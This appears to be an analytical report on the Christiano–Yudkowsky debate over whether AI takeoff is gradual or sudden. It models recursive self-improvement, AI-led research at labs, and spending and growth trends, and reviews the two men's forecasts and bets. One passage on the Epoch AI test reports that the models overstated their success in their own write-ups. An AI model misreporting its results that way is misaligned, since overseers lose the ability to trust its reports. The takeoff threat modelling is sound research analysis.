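Yudkowsky could argue that a mathematician who judged AI by the famous problems it had solved would have seen almost nothing until the middle of 2026 and then a transformation. The general index also showed little sign of this change, since even GPT-6 Astra's record score on Epoch AI's separate mathematics scale was only 4 points above its general score. Christiano could argue that scores on mathematics tests had been rising quickly for two years, so anyone who followed them had reason to expect research results. But expecting some results is much weaker than predicting 32 of them. The index doesn't show the score at which models begin to solve unsolved problems, and nobody seems to have estimated it beforehand.

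## Does self-improvement begin gradually or at a threshold?

AI can learn to do AI research. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect the resulting feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, to become extremely fast, but they disagree about how it starts. In his 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a feedback loop can behave completely differently on either side of a threshold, so the mediocre AI might come only a month or even an hour earlier.

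### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky models self-improvement on the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Each neutron in a pile of uranium may split an atom and release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. For AI, *k* is the average number of further improvements of the same size that one improvement makes possible. One improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total number of improvements, including the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

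| *k* | Total improvements from the first one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The criticality threshold is at *k* = 1. Raising *k* steadily from 0 to 0.9 would multiply a laboratory's efforts by ten, and raising it from 0.9 to 1 would remove the limit on that multiplication.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this with the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Fermi had calculated that the reactor would cross the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. With *k* at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of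 a second. Fermi understood his reactor well enough to know this in advance, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands AI that well. He offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI.

The late neutrons also show that growth can be slow after the threshold is crossed. If each round of improvement takes a month, the number of improvements per round takes almost six years to double when *k* is 1.01, about seven months when *k* is 1.1, and one month when *k* is 2. A sudden takeoff therefore requires a *k* well above 1 or very short rounds. Yudkowsky thinks the rounds could be short, because an AI could rewrite its own software or take over more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

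Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that a gentle takeoff needs an unlikely coincidence. Improvements that feed on themselves should either run out or explode, unless they get harder to find at exactly the right rate. But a reader of the 2021 conversations pointed out that in the reactor, the uranium sets *k*, the multiplication factor, and the neutrons multiply without adding any uranium. In AI, the improvements themselves can change *k*, raising it as systems get better at research or lowering it as the easy ideas run out.

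### The crossover

In Christiano's model, both people and AI improve AI, but AI's contribution starts out far smaller. The crossover point comes when the two contributions are equal. On 21 September 2021 he sketched what might follow. While people do the research, each doubling of AI's output takes a year. After AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and so on, so that the whole infinite series of doublings takes one year.

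He called this the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him. He thought it fairly unlikely, because people and AI working together should make faster progress than AI alone. He assumed that AI-driven progress would start at roughly the human pace because, if it were already ten times as fast, the crossover from human-driven to AI-driven progress would have happened earlier.

In his sketch, the pace changes suddenly at the crossover, but this sudden change disappears if the human and AI contributions simply add up. Suppose people alone would double AI's ability once a year, and AI's contribution doubles whenever its ability does.

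| Doubling | AI's share of progress at the start | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth before the crossover | 6% | 11.0 months |
| Third before | 11% | 10.2 months |
| Second before | 20% | 8.8 months |
| Last before | 33% | 7.0 months |
| First after | 50% | 5.0 months |
| Second after | 67% | 3.2 months |
| Third after | 80% | 1.8 months |

Everything after the crossover still happens within twelve months. But progress would have been visibly speeding up for about three years before then, and by the crossover it would be twice as fast as people could manage alone.

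### Two years or two hours

Neither model contains a jump. Yudkowsky's *k* could rise slowly for decades, and Christiano's AI contribution could grow tenfold in a month. If *k* rises by 0.1 a year, there will be a year-long period when self-improvement multiplies every advance at least tenfold but hasn't run away. At 0.1 a week, that period will last only a week.

Christiano also put the question in terms of calendar time. He guessed that the time an AI would need to take off by itself would halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, or thirteen years at that rate, so an AI that needed two years would finish long before anyone could build one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years before the faster one. For the gap to be no more than two years, the takeoff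 time would have to halve at least every eight weeks or so.

AI has improved faster than Christiano's guess implies. If better methods triple efficiency and bigger budgets quadruple compute each year, and the time needed for takeoff falls in proportion, that time halves thirteen times in less than four years. His conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

The calculation also assumes that every AI has some finite takeoff time. Both men agreed that GPT-3 had no finite takeoff time. Yudkowsky didn't think it would take off even if it could run for a billion times longer, and Christiano thought it would just keep producing web pages. Cotra suggested that they disagreed about how long the takeoff time would be when it first became finite. Yudkowsky expects it to start quite short, and Christiano expects it to start long and then shrink.

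A reader compared Yudkowsky's view to a locomotive missing one vital part. It moves only as fast as people can push it until somebody fits the part, then accelerates to full speed without ever settling at a speed in between. Another reader replied that the first steam engines were feeble pumps, and that engineers took a long time to build one that could move its own weight. That is true of steam engines, but it can't show whether AI research has a vital part of this kind. A better test is how far AI gets in research today with and without people's help.

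### Doublings of software per doubling of effort

Economists describe the loop more carefully using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth, Tom Houlden and others used this approach in work published in 2025 and 2026 to study whether better software alone could cause a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If their extra work produces more than one further doubling, progress accelerates, and if it produces less than one, it slows.

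*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, gives the underlying equation for the growth of efficiency, *A*: d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β), where *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research, *L* equals compute, *C*, times *A*, so d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β). This growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. In these terms, *r* is λ/β.

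If researchers never duplicate work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | The fifth doubling takes | The first five take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 16 years | 25 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 6 months | 22 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 15 months |
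| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 12 days | 7 months |

In 2025 Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a central value of 1.2. They gave a software takeoff about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20 per cent chance of fitting more than ten years of progress into that time.

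Crossing the threshold at *r* = 1 has a rather gradual effect. An *r* of 0.8 and an *r* of 1.2 eventually lead to opposite outcomes, but the first five doublings take 22 months at 0.8 and 12 months at 1.2. Christiano's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the limiting case in which ideas never get harder to find. This fits his description of it as the extreme.

The estimates of *r* are weak. One end of their range gives 25 years and the other gives seven months, so they are little help in predicting which future to expect. Calculating *r* from the past requires knowing how fast efficiency has improved, and published figures range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. Researchers also had more compute for experiments every year, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the extra chips.

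Ord adds two objections. An efficiency gain only provides more copies of the same AI, but an AI could also do research that makes it smarter, so the model may understate what is possible. Each round of self-improvement also takes time, and growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless that time shrinks towards zero. In Christiano's series, the fifth doubling takes eleven days. If developers need a month to train and test each new AI, they couldn't keep to that schedule for long, although each new AI might still be much better than the last.

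### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

AIs that do research need chips for their experiments as well as for running themselves. Davidson's 2023 forecast, in an example quoted by Astral Codex Ten, illustrates how much labour could suddenly become available. About 20,000 good researchers worked on AI software. By the time AI matches them, doubling efficiency might take 4 million person-years, or two centuries of work for those 20,000 people. But a company could by then run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the compute it had used for training, and they would finish in about a month.

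That assumes they need only labour. Economists use a number called ρ to describe how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of another input. When ρ is 0, extra labour always helps, though less and less. When it is below 0, the scarcer input eventually limits output, however much labour is added. Suppose labour and compute matter equally, and a field gets 5,000 times as much labour but no more compute.

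| ρ | Research goes faster by | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 times | None |
| −0.1 | 29 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.5 | 3.9 times | 4 times |

Davidson set ρ at −0.5 because he thought it fitted the most similar parts of the economy. His full model has more than sixty parameters and still produces a fast takeoff under most settings, partly because it lets AI speed up the supply of chips. In this simpler calculation, the same value turns 100 million new researchers into a fourfold gain. But the evidence for ρ comes from industries that added machines and workers in ordinary proportions, and nobody has observed a 5,000-fold increase in labour. AI researchers might also find experiments that need much less compute, since people have discovered some widely used methods with a tiny fraction of what large models need.

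Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much compute matters. Yudkowsky thought that doubling the amount of hardware might bring AI about three months closer, while Christiano guessed about a year. Yudkowsky also expected software to matter increasingly as general intelligence approached, and thought this should be visible beforehand. If hardware matters less, a chip shortage would do less to slow a takeoff.

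### AI as a researcher

AI agents now do much of the routine work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

Inventing new methods is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results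 are little evidence of an ability to invent.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then reviewed and rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which summarises the study, points out that most other tests, unlike much real research, use narrow tasks whose success is easy to check.

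These two studies cover only three research questions, and the human work they use as a standard is probably better than most, but other evidence is consistent with their findings. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) examines a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One human contributor cut the training time by 21 per cent with a method based on original mathematical work. Four recent improvements are labelled as AI-assisted. In a separate case, an AI system made a piece of AlphaFold's code more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the problem said its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

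Judgement about what to try next may be catching up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

AI is already useful to researchers who direct its work, as Christiano's model predicts. When it works alone on an open question, it makes a little progress or fails, like the locomotive before somebody fits the missing part.

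### From under 1 per cent to 26 per cent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, comes closest to measuring the crossover directly. It estimates that Claude, supervised by people, led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. The rating scale builds on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it.

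The rise is far quicker than Christiano's numbers would suggest. In the version of his model where the two contributions are added together, AI's share takes nearly five years to grow from 1 to 26 per cent. To grow that much in six months, AI's contribution has to double about every five weeks, which is faster than the eight-week doubling that Yudkowsky's side requires in the argument about two years and two hours.

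But the share of work that AI leads can differ from the share of progress it contributes. An activity counts as led by AI once its rating reaches a threshold, so a small improvement can push many activities over it together. If a quarter of Anthropic's work was just below the threshold in February, a slight improvement in Claude would have been enough to move that work above it. Anthropic also used its own models to judge its models, and outsiders can't easily check whether they applied the same standard to both months.

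The speed of research has changed much less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Claude was already writing a large majority of the code added to the company's main products and systems, so writing code evidently wasn't what held research back. In the additive model, progress reaches twice the human pace exactly at the crossover, so a speed-up of less than two means Anthropic hadn't reached it. If human ideas play the part of neutrons that enter the reactor from outside, the same speed-up means that *k* was below 0.5, short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction.

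How long that will take depends on how one extrapolates from two data points. If the share keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it will be about 51 per cent in February 2027. If instead the ratio of AI-led to human-led work keeps growing about 35-fold every six months, as it did between February and August, the share will be about 92 per cent by then. Both extrapolations fit the data, and Christiano would be more comfortable with the first. The data count against the purest form of the threshold view, in which AI does almost none of the research until it can do all of it. Yudkowsky never committed to that form, though, and six months gives people little time to act on a warning.

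### Smooth until AI does the research

Some people who followed the debate take a position between the two men. They expect gradual progress, roughly as Christiano does, until AI can do research without people, and then a leap to superhuman ability within months. One of them argued that progress is gradual before that point because chips and investment set the pace, and both change slowly. After it, AI's much greater speed of thought suddenly matters, because slow human researchers no longer hold it back. Davidson similarly forecasts that superhuman systems will follow soon after human-level ones, mainly because human-level AI would multiply software research more than tenfold.

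Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose AI does a fraction *s* of research work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), the same formula as for the reactor. Automating the first half of the work doubles the pace, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. So *s* can rise steadily and still produce nearly all the acceleration at the end.

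Christiano's argument that many small contributions average out is also weaker for self-improvement, because it applies best to broad measures such as the output of a whole industry. Research ability is narrower, and one reader expected it to improve in bursts even if the average of all abilities improved smoothly.

A weakness of this position is that the outcome depends on the last few per cent of *s*. If people remain better than AI at choosing questions and recognising wrong answers, *s* could stay at 90 per cent for years, and the speed-up would stop at tenfold. Agents in the Epoch AI and Kirgis tests failed in roughly this way, although they had no trouble with the engineering. If AI instead gains these skills soon after the others, the intermediate view implies a long period like the one Christiano expects, followed by something very close to what Yudkowsky fears.

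Outsiders may have trouble telling which is happening. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant skills are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually wide access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Researchers at both organisations who had seen that evidence remained very uncertain how to interpret it.

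## Do spending, revenue and economic growth rise first?

Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies, but they can track spending and revenue. Christiano likes to test his view against economic measures, because people pay for what they care about. He expects investment in AI, income from AI and then world output to rise steeply before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful system. By late 2026, investment and income had risen enormously, but world output had hardly departed from its earlier trend.

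### The four-year doubling

Christiano's best-known prediction is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, after 3.5 per cent in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). At 3.1 per cent a year, output grows by about 13 per cent in four years and takes about 23 years to double.

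A slower version of the prediction would give earlier warning. In this version, output doubles in eight years (about 9 per cent growth a year) before it doubles in two (about 41 per cent). The world economy has nearly always followed this pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, and the older one seems to coincide with the beginning of farming. Estimates of output that far back are very rough. Still, to fail Christiano's test, the economy would have to accelerate more abruptly than it did in the Industrial Revolution.

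### Why Yudkowsky expects no such period

Yudkowsky thinks governments already forbid many of the things that would make the world much richer, such as moving freely between countries or building more houses, and that AI wouldn't change this. Flawless machine translation, for example, would do little for trade and migration, because most of the barriers to them aren't linguistic. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says cleverness is rewarded in the economy only when there is enough of it to get round the rules. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been as illegal as the original, so getting round the rules required inventing Bitcoin.

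He also expects the economy to find little use for partly capable systems. He says a sensible world would already be building new cities where only self-driving cars may use the roads, so that a car that copes with 99 per cent of situations would be good enough. Nobody is building such cities. He thinks there may be a few months or years of "strange half-genius systems", but says they still won't be allowed to build houses (Christiano and colleagues).

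Yudkowsky objects to the four-year doubling partly because of bureaucracy, but he also thinks the prediction is strangely specific. It requires an AI general enough to double the world economy but not general enough to build a much better AI, and it requires every other developer to fail to build a much better AI during those four years too.

Christiano answers that growth would start in other industries: chips, computers, data centres, solar panels, robots, power lines and factories of every kind. Some governments might block these, but he doubts that all of them would. He thinks housing and health care, which are slow to change, don't matter much at the start of a takeoff in anyone's account of it. Cotra adds that companies can transform research, manufacturing and shipping with little regulation and no contact with the public.

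Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said that if the production of computing hardware were 2.5 per cent of world output and quadrupled, that would start to feel like part of a takeoff, even though total output would rise by only about a tenth. The boom of 2026 is in these same industries. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the IMF's forecasts, quotes the fund's head as saying that AI hardware and related products make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods. So regulation hasn't stopped growth in the part of the economy that Christiano named, though it is unclear whether that growth will spread.

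### A smooth curve can fail the test

Suppose AI does exactly the same work as people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output grows by 3 per cent a year, while AI output triples each year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
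| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the four years before year 0, and then doubles again in a single year. Christiano's prediction comes true, but growth in the first of the four years looks almost ordinary.

If human output *h* grows by 3 per cent a year and AI output *a* grows by a factor of *g* each year, the first one-year doubling starts when 1.03*h* + *ga* = 2(*h* + *a*), which gives *a* = 0.97*h*/(*g* − 2). With *g* = 10, it starts when AI produces only 12 per cent as much as people. Total output has then grown by about 26 per cent in the previous four years rather than doubling, so the prediction fails. It fails whenever *g* is above about 3.2.

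AI output grows steadily in both cases. The test therefore measures how fast it grows, and a failed test would not show that anything had jumped.

Christiano used a version of this model in a later comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that even gradual progress in AI might barely affect output until AI was about to transform the economy. He raised his probability that the test would fail from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50, but nearly all of the increase was in scenarios close to the dividing line. He put the probability of a much more sudden takeoff below 10 per cent. Growth could stay on the slow side of the line because people and AI may produce more together than separately, and because AI research needs new chips as well as labour. It could be faster because most AI systems may work on improving AI, which would speed up progress while AI was still a small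 part of the economy.

He thought the biggest question was how much AI would earn before it transformed the world. If its revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he expected his prediction to come true. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the prediction came true would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

### Has anyone spent $50 billion on one model?

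Yudkowsky offered some milder markers that people could check sooner. He said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AI project would look at least a little like Christiano's world. Spending $10 trillion would look strongly like it, and he guessed that this was about twenty times as probable on Christiano's view as on his own. If that ratio is right, seeing such spending would make someone who had thought the two views equally likely about 95 per cent confident in Christiano's.

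Christiano described a scenario in which Google spends $100 billion on training one model. He put the whole effort, including research, data centres and chip manufacturing, at roughly $10 trillion, though he gave that figure after seeing Yudkowsky's. He added that a fast takeoff becomes significantly more likely as the total gets smaller.

Yudkowsky described the $50 billion both as spending on a "megaproject" and as money invested in one model. The difference matters because AI companies now spend very different amounts on megaprojects and on single models.

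| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training one leading model | About $1 billion in 2024 |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme | $500 billion planned over four years |
| One large technology company's capital spending in 2026 | $135 billion to $220 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | About $895 billion |

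Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview that models costing about $1 billion were in training. If that cost tripled every year, it would be $9 billion in 2026 and would pass $50 billion in 2028. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025. If they build it as planned, it will cost many times $50 billion, but that total covers data centres that will train many models and also run them for customers.

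The company figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and cover everything the four companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. Anthropic's commitments, which Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), cover many years and are mostly for computing and infrastructure. Adding them to the row above would count some data centres twice, because Anthropic rents computing power from companies that build them.

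The weaker marker has therefore been passed in its looser sense, but probably not for a single model. The stronger marker, ten trillion dollars, is still a long way off, at nearly fourteen times what the four companies together will spend this year.

### Is spending rising too fast for Christiano's argument?

Christiano argues for smooth progress but makes an exception for a year in which people spend ten times as much on research as in all earlier history combined.

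Spending is rising fast, but more slowly than that. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their total for the year will be nearly three times that of two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. That is growth of about 70 per cent a year, and at that rate a tenfold rise takes more than four years.

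Christiano's condition compares one year's spending with everything that came before. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending to date at just over $2 trillion, including more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their total for 2026 will therefore be about half of what they spent in all earlier years, and the condition requires ten times as much. Capital spending isn't the same as research spending, but the gap is so large that a better measure is unlikely to close it.

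Physical limits also slow the rise in spending. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. An industry that has to wait for buildings and electricity can't easily increase its computing power tenfold in a year.

Spending in one area can still surge without showing up in total spending, as when companies rushed to train reasoning models. Christiano's exception could therefore apply to a new method even when it doesn't apply to the industry as a whole.

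### Income from AI

In 2021 Christiano expected the value of coding tools such as Codex to rise quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. At that pace, a tool that earned $10 million in 2022 would earn $80 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Code's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release.

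Christiano's curve was far too low. It is less clear whether income jumped, because a successful new product always seems to appear suddenly, and programmers had been paying for GitHub Copilot since 2022. Both men also saw problems with using income as a measure. Christiano thought income might grow more smoothly than the underlying ability because programmers are slow to adopt new tools. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep income well below the value the tools produced.

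Anthropic's total revenue shows the curve better. Fortune reported that it was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. Working backwards from these figures gives revenue for the first two quarters of the year. The last column shows what revenue would have been if it had kept growing at 84 per cent a quarter, its average rate between the third quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026.

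| Quarter | Revenue | At a steady 84 per cent a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $16.0 billion |

The second quarter's rapid growth put Anthropic only about six weeks ahead of its earlier growth curve, and by the next quarter revenue was nearly back on it. This is the kind of smooth progress Christiano predicted, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and some of the new customers may have come from competitors.

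The curve is also very steep. Revenue grew twelvefold in a year, while Christiano guessed in a later comment that AI revenue as a whole was growing two- to fourfold. Even the slower growth of the third quarter works out to 4.7 times a year. If all AI output grew that fast until it rivalled human output, the four-year doubling would never happen, and Christiano's best-known prediction would fail even though growth had been smooth.

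Investors are still paying more for future growth than for present profits. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and its commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate. Christiano said in 2021 that investment driven by hope was consistent with his view. But investment could fall as sharply as it rose if that hope fades, regardless of how the technology develops.

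### Nvidia's markup

In 2021 Christiano predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and he was happy to use TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, for comparison. He believed that Nvidia sold its chips for about ten times what they cost to make, and he expected competitors to erode that markup. He thought Nvidia had kept its lead only because the market had been too small for others to bother with, and that Google had caught up quickly once it tried. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet the year before. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own, but he remarked that such a large markup didn't seem to fit Christiano's view of the world.

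Nvidia's markup grew between the financial year that included September 2021 and the year to January 2025. Its annual reports show its gross margin rising from about 65 per cent to 75 per cent, which means its prices went from just under three times its production costs to four times. These figures cover all its products, and part of the rise came from selling more data-centre chips and fewer cheap gaming chips. The difference in share prices is harder to explain that way. By late October 2025 Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion, roughly nine times as much as in September 2021, while TSMC's shares had risen about two and a half times.

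Christiano had said that the move away from Nvidia's chips would come eventually, so he may yet be right about the direction. But he argues more generally that large rewards attract competitors who quickly close the gap, and competitors did not close the gap with Nvidia for at least three years, despite one of the largest rewards in business. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a leader can stay well ahead while rivals spend billions. It isn't evidence that AI itself will improve in jumps, since a company can keep its lead while its products improve steadily.

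### Heavy spending, ordinary growth

In 2021 Christiano named some signs that would make him think Yudkowsky was right. One was low investment in AI even when systems could fully replace programmers. Another was AI that looked very intelligent but added little value. He also mentioned giant projects in which a company like Google automates its own work without much effect on anyone else.

The first sign has clearly not appeared. When Christiano described an industry with trillions of dollars in investment and revenue, Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Revenue is still far below that level, but the four companies' total capital spending has already passed $2 trillion. This boom is evidence for Christiano's view, since he expected it and Yudkowsky largely didn't. The evidence is weak, though, because Yudkowsky also said his view allowed for a rush of investment before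 the end.

The second sign is partly present. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano and Yudkowsky had given odds on this feat that were tied to world growth. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI companies are also automating their own research. But the IMF notes that while studies find large gains in particular kinds of work, the effect on economy-wide figures is limited. In its optimistic scenario, where productivity gains are larger and come earlier, world output in 2029 is only 0.6 per cent higher than in its main forecast. That adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, whereas Christiano's test requires about 16.

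AI does add value, since customers are paying Anthropic at a rate of $68 billion a year. But that is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. The four companies' extra investment since 2024 is larger but still small, at about 0.4 per cent of world output, spread over two years.

AI investment is offsetting an energy shock from war in the Middle East that has kept oil above $100 a barrel, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). Growth of 3.1 per cent therefore reflects both effects, and a year of 5 per cent might only mean that the energy shock had ended. In 2021, Yudkowsky raised a similar problem with Christiano's prediction that world growth would very likely reach 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. He agreed that this would look like the world Christiano expected if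 AI had clearly caused it, but not if the economy was just recovering from a pandemic.

Ordinary growth today is weak evidence for choosing between the two views. Yudkowsky expects it to last until the end, and in the simple model above, Christiano's view also gives growth of only 6 per cent in the first of the four years, and less before that. But ordinary growth does rule out a combination that Christiano's prediction would otherwise allow, in which AI transforms the economy very soon and output doubles over four years first. If the first one-year doubling began in 2030, output would have to double between 2026 and 2030. If the IMF's forecast of 3.4 per cent growth for 2027 is right, growth would have to average about 25 per cent over the three years after that.

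## The forecasts the two men recorded and how they turned out

Economic growth might not show who was right for decades, so in September 2021 Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for bets that would be settled sooner. He offered to bet on test scores, wages, the size of industries or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose. Both eventually gave odds on two mathematical feats that AI has since achieved. Yudkowsky's odds were somewhat more accurate on both, but the results are better evidence of how fast AI has improved than of whether it improves in jumps.

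### Why they found it so hard to bet

When forecasting a few years ahead, both men worked in much the same way, by finding a trend and extending it. Yudkowsky said that if Christiano expected computer chips to stay on trend for three more years, he would too, because he knew nothing special about chips. He also imagined how a bet on AI trends would fall through. He would point out that AI was taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano would then adopt that trend too, and they would have no disagreement to bet on.

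Yudkowsky's strongest predictions are about the very end, when, as he put it, "bets can no longer settle". But in a comment on Christiano's February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he listed three earlier signs that would favour Christiano: world output doubling over four years, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much. He also didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the danger of AI with the wrong goals, so only the doubling of world output remained as an earlier sign.

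Christiano was happy to bet on economic growth. He gave a 25 per cent chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if growth went, for example, from under 10 per cent one year to 50 per cent the next. But Christiano admitted the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

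Yudkowsky was more interested in betting that some trend would break upward, without saying which. He said that in 2015 he couldn't have named Go as the trend that would break. He compared the bet to buying insurance against sharp market moves, and complained that Christiano would sell it only at the ordinary price. Christiano saw nothing odd in this, since he didn't claim that trends never break. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying people like Christiano were surprised by reality, but wouldn't name anything that would surprise them next.

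To solve this problem, Cotra proposed that they choose several tests, such as MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and plot how scores on each had risen with model size. Yudkowsky would then bet that more than a certain number of these trends would break upward within two or three years. Because the trends related scores to model size rather than to dates, a company couldn't break one just by building a bigger model. Cotra thought they could find someone to do the work.

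Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle the terms. They would have to define a break in a trend and give odds on it, and he expected both of them to look up how often such trends had broken before and arrive at the same odds. He also thought that scores on a known test would probably stay on trend, partly because developers aim at such tests. He expected the bigger surprises in how intelligent a system seemed to people, which is much harder to bet on.

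A set of bets would have provided more evidence than a single one. Christiano worked through an example in which he gives each of eight unlikely events a 4 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12 per cent. If the events are independent and none happens, the likelihood ratio is (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2, in Christiano's favour. Each event that does happen contributes a factor of 3 in Yudkowsky's favour.

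| Events that happen, out of eight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two | 5.3 for Yudkowsky |
| Three | 17.5 for Yudkowsky |

Even eight bets could easily give a misleading result. If Yudkowsky's odds were exactly right, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that none of the events would happen, and that outcome would favour Christiano.

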